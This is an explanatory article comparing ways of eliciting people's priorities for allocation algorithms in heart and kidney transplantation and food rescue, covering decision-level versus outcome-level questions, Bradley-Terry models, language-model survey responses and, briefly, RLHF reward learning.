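# Asking People to Compare Outcomes Rather Than Decisions When Designing Allocation Algorithms

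## What are people asked to compare when an algorithm learns their priorities?

An allocation algorithm decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a donor organ, a food-bank delivery, a public housing unit or a share of a budget. Someone must first define a good allocation, and designers often give part of that job to patients, professionals or the public. They show people pairs of options, ask which is better, and fit a formula to the answers, a process researchers call preference elicitation. The pairs can describe quite different things. Designers might ask which of two patients should get a heart or how many people should survive the waiting list, and the answers to these questions are different kinds of evidence.

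Heart transplantation in the United States is a useful example because demand for organs far exceeds supply (more than 100,000 people are on US waiting lists for solid organs of all kinds) and the goals of allocation conflict. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation has no single objective to optimize. A heart could go to the candidate closest to death, to the one who would live longest with it, or to one nearby, so that it spends less time in transit.

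A *policy* is the complete rule that determines which candidate is offered a given heart. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US policy, which sorts candidates into classes by medical urgency, age group, blood type and distance from the donor hospital, then ranks those within each class by waiting time. OPTN has been working on a replacement that would give every candidate a single points total. Its board paused that work in July 2025, and a committee summary from OPTN (2025) describes a pause of months, up to roughly a year. In October 2026, HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) still treated the six-status urgency system as current.

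### One concern, three questions

Suppose a respondent worries about people dying while they wait for a heart transplant. A designer could ask about this worry in three ways to learn how much it should count.

A **decision-level comparison** presents one case and asks which of two decisions a person prefers. For example, one donor heart is available, and it suits both candidate A, who is 62 and in intensive care on a temporary heart pump, and candidate B, who is 35 and waiting at home. Who should get it? Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people recruited online similar questions about kidneys. Each fictional patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Every participant judged all 28 possible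 pairs of the eight possible patients. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, define the method generally as fixing one input to the rule, taking two outputs that the rule could produce for it, and asking which the person prefers. They list studies that have done this for kidneys, food banks, medical resources and the trolley problem.

In **attribute weighting**, people compare attributes rather than patients. OPTN ran a public exercise of this kind for heart allocation from January to March 2024. Participants saw two attributes at a time, such as one candidate's high medical urgency and another's closeness to the donor hospital, and judged which should matter more, and by how much, if everything else were equal. A standard procedure called the analytic hierarchy process converted these judgments into percentage weights. OPTN's *Continuous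 Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports 702 responses. Medical urgency received 37.4 percent of the weight, priority for children 23.7 percent, priority for people who had once donated an organ themselves 14.1 percent, and being very near the donor hospital about 3 percent. Patients, professionals and the general public all ranked the seven attributes in the same order.

In an **outcome-level comparison**, the respondent sees two sets of results for the whole system and picks the better one, without seeing individual patients or scoring factors. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used this format to study heart allocation. One screen in the study offered this choice.

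| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average life-years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of candidates who get no transplant | 53.5% (2,324 deaths a year) | 67.4% (1,632 deaths a year) |
| Candidates who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% (3,857 a year) | 75.2% (3,762 a year) |
| Transplant rate, candidates from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% (626 a year) | 57.2% (572 a year) |
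| Transplant rate, candidates who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% (651 a year) | 26.8% (669 a year) |
| Average miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 |

Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A, but also 95 fewer transplants and a lower chance of getting a heart for people from poorer places. Respondents could choose A, choose B or answer that the two were too close to call. The options were hypothetical, and neither had to be achievable under a real policy.

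### From a preferred result to a policy

Each column of that table is an *outcome profile*, a list of numbers that describes what a policy brings about. A *utility function* is a formula that turns a profile into one number, so that a profile the person prefers gets a higher number. The simplest useful version is a *linear utility*, which multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

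U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here the x's are the six results and the w's are the weights. Zilberstein and colleagues first put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, so they reverse the mileage scale. The weights cannot be negative and sum to 1. Only their proportions matter, since doubling all of them would not change any comparison.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows what an answer can reveal. It has only two results, life-years and the transplant rate for disadvantaged candidates. Option A scores 0.5 and 0.7 on them, and Option B scores 0.6 and 0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B scores slightly higher overall, by 0.57 to 0.56. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.56. The options tie when life-years have a weight of two-thirds, so if people's preferences are linear, anyone who picks B gives life-years more than two-thirds of the weight.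 Linear preferences mean that an extra life-year is always worth the same amount of fairness, however much of either the system already provides.

A utility function scores policies, and *policy optimization* is the computer search for one that scores well. In the heart study, the computer uses historical records of real donors and candidates to find allocations with high scores, and learns a rule for making offers as hearts arrive. Respondents don't see the rule while they answer, and they don't need an opinion about how it should work.

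The process goes from people's answers to weights, then to a policy, and then to results. All three formats turn answers into weights, but the weights attach to different things.

In the outcome-level format they attach to results. They state the goal, and the search for a policy comes afterwards.

In attribute weighting, the weights apply to features of a candidate and become part of the policy itself. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Hearts* (2024) describes the proposed points total, called the composite allocation score. Each attribute has a rating scale from 0 to 100 percent, and its weight is the number of points a candidate gets at the top of the scale. If the committee had adopted the survey's weights unchanged, an adult at the top of the urgency scale would get 37.4 points for urgency. A child only 40 percent of the way up would get 15 points for urgency plus 23.7 for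 being a child, and would rank just ahead if other things were equal. The committee sets the actual weights, and it planned to ask specialists in optimization and simulation what different weights would lead to, so the process considers results only after the public has answered.

When people compare decisions, their answers produce weights for types of patient, and these weights also go directly into the policy. Freedman and colleagues gave each of their eight patient types a weight and used these weights in a program that matches kidney donors with recipients. The program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the weights to choose among the solutions that reached that number. The researchers restricted the weights to this role because they thought it wrong to let them decide whether two patients of one type should outweigh three of another, a question no participant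 had answered.

Eight types is also very few. With ten yes-or-no features instead of three, there would be 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* warns that a comprehensive set of comparisons would put a prohibitive burden on the people answering. Designers therefore use a statistical model to estimate the answers for pairs that people weren't asked about.

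### The Bradley-Terry model

As Flanigan and Si observe, researchers who collect decision-level answers often fit a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, or a close relative of it. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, survey the many separate lines of reasoning that lead to it. The model treats each comparison as a contest and gives each option a positive score. If A's score is *a* and B's score is *b*, then

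P(A chosen over B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose 63 of 100 people choose heart candidate A over candidate B. If *a* is set at 1, *b* must be about 0.59, because 1 / 1.59 is about 0.63. Scores of 100 and 59 would work equally well, since only the ratio matters. Some papers, such as *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (2024), write each score as an exponential, so the difference between the two exponents determines the probability. With more than two options, the model usually has to compromise, because one score per option cannot reproduce every percentage exactly. The scores measure how reliably people pick one option over another, not how much better they think it is. In the kidney survey, the top patient type scored more than four times as high as the runner-up, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this does not make saving the first more than four times as important.

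The model can also be fitted to one person's choices or to a group's. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to the kidney study, notes that the original pooled every respondent's comparisons into a single set of scores. The heart study instead learned a separate utility function for each person and then averaged the weights. Either method of combining responses can be used with either kind of question.

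### Ends and means

Ends are the results people want from a system, such as fewer deaths, more years of life, or a fair chance for patients who are hard to match. Means are the decisions and rules that produce those results, such as giving a particular heart to the candidate in intensive care or awarding 37 points for urgency.

In the OPTN exercise, the public gave nearness a weight of about 3 percent. Committee members found this low and suggested that it might need to be somewhat higher to make allocation more efficient. They were considering what effect the weight would have, whereas participants had been asked how much nearness matters. Both are sensible ways to think about a weight, but they can lead to different numbers.

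Some people will draw the line between ends and means differently. Someone may believe that the sickest candidate has a claim to the heart regardless of the effect on yearly totals, and for that person putting the sickest first is part of the goal. Flanigan and Si's definitions allow for this view because they let a person's utility depend on the whole rule, including how it treats each case. An outcome profile, however, includes only the results its designers chose to list.

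### Decision or outcome, one person or many

The options can describe a decision or its results, and they can concern one person at a time or everyone the system serves. These two distinctions are easy to confuse. A question about two patients is usually about a decision, and a question about the whole system is usually about results, but neither has to be.

The question about the 62-year-old man in intensive care and the 35-year-old at home could also describe outcomes. The older man would live about six more years with the heart and die this month without it, while the younger candidate would gain about nine years. The question is still about one heart and two people, but a respondent who cares about life-years can now use that information to answer it. By contrast, asking whether the policy should always offer hearts to candidates in intensive care before candidates at home covers thousands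 of people but doesn't describe any outcomes.

The kidney survey described each patient's age, drinking and cancer history, but not how much the patient stood to gain from a transplant. Participants who cared about years of life had to guess how many each patient would gain, and some may have misjudged the effect of skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever makes such judgments for a real exchange should be able to get expert advice on this kind of prognosis. So when answers about two patients differ from answers about yearly totals, the cause could be the missing information about outcomes or the change of scale, and comparing the two formats as they usually appear cannot separate these explanations.

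### The claim

Zilberstein and colleagues object that the usual "decision-level approach conflates the means with the ends." They trace this distinction to a 2015 paper on kidney exchange by John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm (Sandholm also co-wrote the heart study), which applied it to optimizing policies. Zilberstein and colleagues extend it to the questions people answer, and they object both to asking people to weight attributes and to asking them to choose between patients.

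One criticism is that people who choose between patients or weigh scoring factors are reasoning about how to allocate hearts, so their answers do not directly capture what they want the system to achieve. Another is that these answers do not give a computer an objective to optimize when it searches for the best policy. Zilberstein and colleagues propose having stakeholders state the long-run goals and using optimization to determine which patient should get which heart.

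## What has been learned by asking which recipient should come first?

Researchers had been asking people to choose between patients for nearly a decade before Zilberstein and colleagues criticized the practice. The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, first published in 2018 and extended in 2020, shows what such questions can produce. It covers the whole process, from deciding what to ask about to simulating an exchange that uses the answers.

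### From a survey to a score

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing living donors are incompatible with them. Two patient-donor pairs can swap, with each donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient, and larger loops are possible. Exchanges often give some patients extra weight, and Freedman and colleagues say committees set these weights ad hoc. They wanted to see whether the weights could be based on people's moral judgments instead.

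The researchers first needed to know which facts about a patient people consider acceptable to use. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, was named 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. The numbers then fell sharply, to 18 for having dependents and 9 for a criminal record, and they kept only the top three attributes.

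The survey's wording partly shaped the list. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. The question was also open-ended, so people named whatever came to mind, and many more might have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked about it directly. The category "expected future" covered life expectancy and quality of life after surgery. Only eight people named it as something to consider, so the next survey left it out and didn't tell participants how much each patient stood to gain.

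That survey, which used eight fictional patients, produced 8,092 choices. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these choices and set the top patient's score at 1.

| Patient's age, drinking before diagnosis, other health | How often people chose this patient | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rare, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
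| 30, heavy, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, rare, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rare, skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered a great deal, but drinking and health could together outweigh it. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored higher (0.070) than a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer (0.036). These scores imply that about 66 percent of people would choose the older patient, since 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036) is roughly 0.66. Heavy drinking also lowered a patient's score more than cancer did.

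The question participants answered differs slightly from the problem the algorithm solves. Participants read about kidney waiting lists and imagined giving one available kidney to one of two people, whereas the algorithm that would use their answers arranges swaps among many patient-donor pairs at once.

### Scores as tie-breakers

Once the program by Freedman and colleagues has found the largest number of patients it can match, Q, it searches again with a new objective that brings in the scores:

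maximize the sum of the matched patients' scores, subject to matching at least Q patients

Suppose the pool has one patient with blood type A whose donor is type B, and two patients with type B whose donors are type A. The first pair can swap with either of the other pairs, but not both. Q is 2 either way, so which type B patient gets a kidney depends on the scores.

In another example, the program can arrange either a loop of three transplants or a swap of two. It always picks the loop, whoever the patients are, because the designers decided that more transplants are better. Nobody asked the respondents whether they agreed. Someone who would accept slightly fewer transplants to give, say, hard-to-match patients a better chance could not express that by choosing between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

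To test the effect of the scores, the researchers built a simulator using tools from FutureMatch, the 2015 kidney exchange system by Dickerson and Sandholm. Pairs joined and left a pool every day for five simulated years, and half of all planned matches fell through, as many do in real exchanges. They ran the simulation 20 times with the priorities and 20 times without.

Without priorities, patients of every type had about a 62 percent chance of a match. With priorities, the overall rate was still about 62 percent, but patients of the top type got matches nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. The three types whose chances fell most clearly were the 70-year-olds who drank heavily, had had cancer, or both.

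This change mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB, or both. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate as before, whatever their scores. Two 70-year-old heavy drinkers with identical scores could therefore have very different chances of a match, depending on blood types, which the survey did not include.

The researchers also tested how much the exact scores mattered. They kept the order of the eight types but replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights, from 1 for the top type to 0.993 for the bottom. The matches hardly changed, and other weights with the same order gave similar results. Freedman and colleagues conclude that the matches depend almost entirely on the ranking.

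This makes sense for a tie-breaker. When the number of transplants is fixed, the choice is often between two patients for one place, and their order is enough to settle it. The finding would not carry over to a program whose weights could also change the number of transplants. Suppose the loop of three and the swap of two share one patient. Besides that patient, the swap would include one of the top type, and the loop would include two of the bottom type. With the original scores, the swap wins by 1 to about 0.006, and one fewer transplant takes place. With the evenly spaced weights, the loop wins by 1.986 to 1. The weights matter little in the actual program only because its designers had already decided not to let them change the number of transplants, which is where they would matter most.

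Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the general population. The researchers think a serious version should involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff.

### Letting a community's models vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a direct stake in the algorithm. They partnered with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organizations that can use it. Someone has to decide which organization receives each donation. Sending it to the nearest one shortens the volunteer's drive, but an organization farther away may need it more.

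Over about a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's staff helped design an algorithm for these matches. Participants compared possible recipients, and each ended up with a computational model of their views. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking. The algorithm then gives staff its recommendations with an explanation.

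In an invented example of the rule, five models rank a pantry, a shelter and a school, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school third. The other two rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The shelter gets the food with seven points, against six for the pantry and two for the school. It wins even though most models rank the pantry first, because none rank the shelter last. Unlike the pooled scores of the kidney study, this method keeps each person's view separate until the vote, which makes it easier to see who disagrees with whom.

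Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that they trusted the combined algorithm and considered it fair. When the researchers ran the algorithm on records of past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's managers made decisions. However, the method people use to build a model may influence the beliefs they express through it.

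The project's stated aim was for community members to define the algorithm's optimization goals, but their models vote only on where a single donation should go. The researchers found the improvement in equity when they tested the combined algorithm. This result is good evidence that the group's combined judgments led to a better distribution than the dispatchers had achieved. It doesn't show how much extra driving the participants would have accepted for a given gain in equity over a year, because voting on one donation doesn't address that question.

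### What goes on when people choose

Both projects needed formulas that could stand in for people's judgments. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked at how well simple formulas fit the way people reason. They interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. Each participant discussed which facts about patients should count, then talked through three choices, each between two patients. The patients could differ in expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

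Some people reasoned roughly as a scoring formula does, giving each patient points and counting some points more than others. Others went down a list of priorities, looking first at years of life gained and turning to dependents only if the years were close. Many first simplified the problem by ignoring differences that seemed too small to matter. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they were given. One said that leaving two children without a parent was not clearly worse than leaving one, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Several thought waiting time became important only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

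A linear formula cannot represent such reasoning, because it adds the same number of points for each additional child. If someone puts a parent of one ahead of a patient with no children but treats one child and two as equivalent, that number would have to be above zero in the first comparison and zero in the second. A designer can fix this by recording only whether a patient has children, but must first find out that this person thinks that way, and the next respondent may count every child. Some participants thought dependents mattered only if the patient was young, so the weight on dependents would have to change with the patient's age. Freedman and colleagues had only eight patient types, so they could allow for such combinations by giving each type its own score.

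People who agreed that an attribute mattered could also have different reasons for thinking so. Some interviewees saw heavy drinking as a sign that a patient might not look after a new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had already done. In a survey, both groups would pick the light drinker, so their answers would look the same.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about what should count, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One participant first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then found them hard to ignore because they seemed to indicate quality of life after surgery. When the interviewers showed participants several decision strategies, many said that weighing attributes came closest to what they had been doing, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not how much more. Many also confused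 the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and Keswani and colleagues deliberately included hard cases. They took two of their three comparisons from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which had found that many people changed their answers to these questions when asked again at another time. Answers were less stable in cases people found more difficult. That study examined individuals, so a group's overall preferences could stay fairly steady even as its members change their answers. Instability still makes a model of any one person less reliable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) found that simple models predict people's answers less well when those answers are unstable, and that the predictions get worse over time.

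### Indecision, and whether a language model could answer instead

Participants in the kidney survey had to pick one of the two patients every time, so a person who thought both deserved the kidney equally produced the same kind of data as a person with a firm view. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) drew on earlier experiments in which people could also choose to flip a coin. People chose to flip across a wide range of cases. Hesitation can be informative, since it may mean that someone sees two strong claims, considers the patients too similar to separate, or wants to know more.

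In the same work, Dickerson and colleagues put kidney questions to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer systems have since replaced. The results bear on whether a language model could answer the survey in place of the public. In 14 cases that varied age, drinking and dependents, people went against the majority's choice 17.3 percent of the time, while the models went against their own most common choice in 0.2 to 6.2 percent of responses. When the researchers added the coin flip, the models rarely used it, and rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them.

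The models' priorities also differed from people's. On the eight patients from Freedman's survey, all the models matched the 289 respondents on the top two and the bottom two. In between, many put light drinking ahead of youth, while the respondents did the reverse. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the younger patient every time, regardless of the patients' other traits. The models matched people closely when one patient was better in every respect, but in cases that had divided people in earlier research, most models often chose the patient whom the majority had rejected. This makes it harder to replace surveys with models, because the models match people best in the easy cases, where designers need the least help.

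Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open language models on choices from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, using 30 answers per person for training and the other ten for testing. Training raised the share of choices the best model predicted correctly from 58 to 77 percent. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 percent, so the language model's general knowledge brought no visible advantage. When people could also flip a coin, training raised the best model's accuracy from 45 to 66 percent. The trained models learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

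Some of the remaining error may come from disagreement among respondents rather than from the models. The questions described the two patients but not the person answering, so a model had to make the same prediction for everyone who saw a given pair, and that prediction was bound to be wrong for some of them if they disagreed.

### Why designers keep using these questions

The question of which of two patients should come first is easy to understand, even if it is hard to answer. A respondent doesn't need to know how an exchange works or whether 9.7 life-years per organ is a lot. Freedman and colleagues' participants answered all 28 questions in seven minutes on average, and payments to participants across the two surveys totaled less than $400. Designers can also fit scores to the answers and use them to rank patients without predicting how the waiting list will look next year, whereas an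 outcome-level approach needs some model of the whole system to get from a stated goal to a policy.

Concrete cases can also reveal disagreements that general principles hide. Lee and colleagues point out that people who fully agree on a principle such as fairness often disagree about how an algorithm should apply it. Choosing between two organizations requires them to take a position on this.

These questions also let people consider moral reasons that don't concern results. The interviewees in the study by Keswani and colleagues thought about patients' past behavior and whether favoring parents would be unfair to people without children. Such concerns are difficult to express as totals for a whole system, and a designer listing outcomes could easily leave them out. Participants raised them because they had to explain their choices, and a survey asking only which patient they picked would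 not have recorded most of them.

Freedman and colleagues needed a simulator to find out who would be worse off because of their respondents' choices, and the respondents didn't have that information when they chose.

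## Why does a choice between two cases not reveal what a person wants the system to achieve?

People who put one patient ahead of another usually have some idea of what will happen next. They may think the patient in intensive care will die without this heart, or that the younger one can safely wait for another. A survey like the one Freedman and colleagues ran records the choice but not these expectations. People with very different views of what a transplant system is for can also make the same choice.

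### What goes into an answer

Suppose Ruth is answering a survey about two heart candidates, and she cares about two results, deaths avoided and life-years gained. She gives each a weight, as in the linear utility described earlier. She also expects the results to depend on which decision, *a* or *b*, the algorithm makes. She will pick *a* if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ > 0

Here w₁ and w₂ are her weights, d₁ is how many more deaths she expects *a* to avoid than *b*, and d₂ is how many more life-years she expects *a* to add. Either difference can be negative.

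To estimate these differences, Ruth has to predict how each patient would do with and without the heart. She also has to make assumptions about later decisions, because the patient who doesn't get this heart stays on the waiting list and may get the next one.

From Ruth's answer, researchers learn only that the sum is positive. In an outcome-level comparison, they show her the differences d₁ and d₂, so they can rule out some weights after each answer. In a decision-level comparison, Ruth estimates the differences herself. Whatever her weights are, some beliefs would make *a* the better choice, so researchers who don't know her beliefs can't rule out any weights from a single answer.

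Now suppose Daniel takes the same survey, with the same two candidates, A in intensive care and B at home. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on deaths avoided | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on life-years gained | 0 | 1 |
| Expected deaths avoided if A gets the heart | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected deaths avoided if B gets the heart | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected life-years gained if A gets the heart | 5 | 7 |
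| Expected life-years gained if B gets the heart | 9 | 4 |
| Weighted difference in favor of A | 0.7 | 3 |
| Choice | A | A |

Ruth cares only about preventing deaths and chooses A because she thinks A is in more danger. Daniel cares only about life-years and also chooses A, because he thinks B would live a long time at home even without a transplant and so has less to gain. If Daniel shared Ruth's beliefs, he would choose B. They would also want different policies. If one candidate had days to live and could gain a single year, while another was stable and could gain eight, Ruth would give the heart to the first and Daniel would give it to the second.

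Two people who both care only about life-years can also disagree about A and B because they predict different outcomes. A survey that pools their answers then treats a disagreement about medicine as a disagreement about values.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a statistical model finds that Ruth gives a patient six points for being ten years younger, on a scale where each year of waiting is worth one point. She might value a life-year at two points and believe the younger patient would gain three more of them, or value it at three points and believe the patient would gain two more. Either way, she would give the same answer to every question about age and waiting time, so her answers reveal only the product of her value and her belief.

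### How hard the predictions are

This would matter less if people's predictions were usually right, because researchers could then fill in the differences from medical data, but transplant outcomes are hard to predict. In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of US heart allocation. They trained a model on about 60,000 past transplants, with 120 facts about each donor and recipient, to predict how long a transplanted heart would last. When the records showed which of two transplants had lasted longer, the model had predicted the right order about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is roughly as good as the best existing models. A second model, which predicted how long candidates would survive on the waiting list, reached about 73 percent. A survey respondent who knows three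 facts about each patient is unlikely to do better.

Respondents also have to guess what other people in the system will do. The system only offers a heart to a candidate, and transplant centers decline most offers, so choosing a candidate in a survey doesn't settle who gets the heart. When Anagnostides and colleagues simulated centers that accepted every offer, the life-years gained rose by roughly 23 percent.

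Someone who favors the sickest patient in order to add years of life may be choosing a poor way to do it, and a survey would record the choice without the reason. The current US rules put the most urgent candidates first, and in the simulations they quite often gave hearts to people predicted to live longer without a transplant. Ruling out those transplants raised the total for January 2019 from 932 life-years to 1,151. These figures depend on imperfect predictions, and the rules are meant more to prevent deaths on the waiting list than to add years.

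### One heart now, another later

A decision today also changes who will be waiting tomorrow, so predictions about each patient aren't enough. Suppose a type O heart becomes available and two patients could use it. One has type AB blood and can accept a heart from a donor of any blood type, while the other has type O blood and can accept only a type O heart. The following numbers are invented, but these blood type rules are real.

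| Patient | Life-years gained from a transplant | Chance of another heart later |
|---|---|---|
| Type AB | 10 | 90% |
| Type O | 9 | 30% |

If a respondent wants as many life-years as possible and looks only at this heart, the AB patient seems the better choice, by 10 years to 9. But the patient who misses out may still get a heart later, which changes the totals:

AB patient first: 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 12.7 expected life-years

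O patient first: 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 expected life-years

Choosing the patient with the larger immediate gain therefore produces 5.3 fewer life-years. Each patient's expected loss from waiting is their gain multiplied by the chance that they will never get another heart. This is 10 × 0.1, or 1 year, for the AB patient and 9 × 0.7, or 6.3 years, for the O patient. The AB patient would have to gain more than 63 years from the transplant to be the better choice.

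A designer could misread either answer. Someone who picks the AB patient may want life-years but not realize how easily that patient could find another heart. A rule based on this answer will produce fewer of the life-years the respondent wanted. Someone who picks the O patient may understand blood types and also care only about life-years. The designer might reasonably conclude that this person would give up some life-years to be fair to patients who are hard to match, even though the person doesn't think this choice gives up any.

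The example is simpler than a real waiting list, where the later heart that goes to the AB patient would otherwise have gone to someone else, whose loss also counts. A full calculation would have to include everyone on the list and all future donors and candidates, which is far more than a respondent can work out from descriptions of two people.

Anagnostides and colleagues measured the effect of blood type with data from real donors and candidates. Their basic policy gave each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years. They then added an adjustment for each blood type, tuned the adjustments on data from January to March 2019, and tested the new policy on the remaining nine months. It gained an average of 31 more life-years a month than the basic policy and did better in eight of the nine months.

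That is an improvement of about 1.6 percent, compared with more than 40 percent in the two-patient example. A fuller version might gain more, because the simulation assumed that centers accept every offer and the policy accounted for future effects only through blood type. But these results suggest that ignoring blood type does little harm across a whole system, even when it leads to a bad choice between two particular patients.

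### Experts set the goal and software finds the means

The adjustments for blood type are an example of *potentials*, an idea from kidney exchange. Exchanges usually arrange the best set of transplants they can from the current pool, although patients and donors keep arriving and leaving. In *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*, a 2012 paper, Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Sandholm proposed estimating how useful each patient or donor could be in later matches. The program subtracts this estimate, called the potential, from the value of matching them now. An unpaired volunteer donor with type O blood has a high potential because the kidney would suit many patients and could start a long chain of transplants.

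Dickerson and Sandholm built *FutureMatch* (2015) on this idea, separating ends from means. Experts choose a high-level goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible in total, and software learns how to achieve it. Dickerson and Sandholm had been running the computational side of a large nationwide kidney exchange, and in their experience, working out how to achieve the goal is something "humans handle poorly."

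The system first makes the experts' goal concrete. It uses records of every US transplant from a living kidney donor since 1987 to estimate how much each possible transplant would contribute to the goal. It then tries out different potentials in a simulator and keeps those that produce the best results over time. When the exchange next looks for matches, the program adjusts the value of each transplant:

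adjusted value = value × (1 − potentials of the two pairs involved)

Suppose one transplant has a value of 10 and its two pairs have potentials that add up to 0.3, while another has a value of 9 and potentials that add up to 0.1. The adjusted values are 7 and 8.1, so the program ranks the second transplant higher. The experts never have to say how many points a blood type deserves. Dickerson and Sandholm judged the resulting matches by the experts' original goal rather than the adjusted values, so an error in learning the weights could not make the results look better than they were.

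On data from real exchanges, the system achieved more of the chosen goal than conventional matching, which doesn't look ahead. Even when the goal included extra priority for groups such as children and patients who are hard to match, the system was more efficient than a conventional exchange that aimed only for efficiency. Experts who had seen only conventional exchanges might have opposed the priority because they expected it to reduce the number of transplants. If so, a designer could have learned something from their opposition about the matching method they were used to, but perhaps little about how much they valued fairness.

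*FutureMatch* starts once the experts have agreed on a goal, so it doesn't test whether comparing outcomes is a good way to find one. Some critics also doubt that people can settle on a goal before they know what the available methods can achieve.

### Trade-offs between means

Decision analysts made a similar distinction long before these systems existed. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Ralph Keeney distinguished fundamental objectives (ends) from means objectives (means). He warned against basing value trade-offs on means objectives. How much of one means is worth giving up for another depends on how much each contributes to the fundamental objectives, which is largely a question of fact.

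His warning applies to attribute weighting as well as to choices between patients. In the OPTN exercise, for example, participants had to judge how much nearness to the donor hospital should count. Few people care about nearness in itself. It matters because a heart deteriorates without a blood supply, and because long trips are expensive and hard to organize. But a rule that favors nearby candidates also leaves fewer people to choose from, and the patient with the most to gain may be far away.

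Anagnostides and colleagues used simulations to estimate the overall effect of raising the maximum distance between donor and transplant center. Going from 500 to 1,000 nautical miles increased the life-years gained by roughly 20 percent, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 added about 8 percent more. They caution that their predictions for long trips may be less reliable because most past transplants covered short distances.

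Two people who care only about life-years could therefore give nearness very different weights, depending on whether they were thinking about the condition of the heart or the choice of patients. Averaging their answers would combine two guesses about how nearness affects life-years, which data could help to estimate. If they were instead asked how many life-years they would give up to save a certain amount of travel, the simulator could be used to estimate that effect.

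### Mistaking good decisions for goals

Researchers who train software on human judgments face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two samples of a system's behavior and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward function*, a formula that scores each step the system takes, then train the system to get a high total score. The reward function is supposed to represent what people want, so it matters what they had in mind when they chose.

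Most of this work assumes that people prefer the sample with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. It measures this with *regret*, which is how much worse the behavior is than the best possible from the same starting point.

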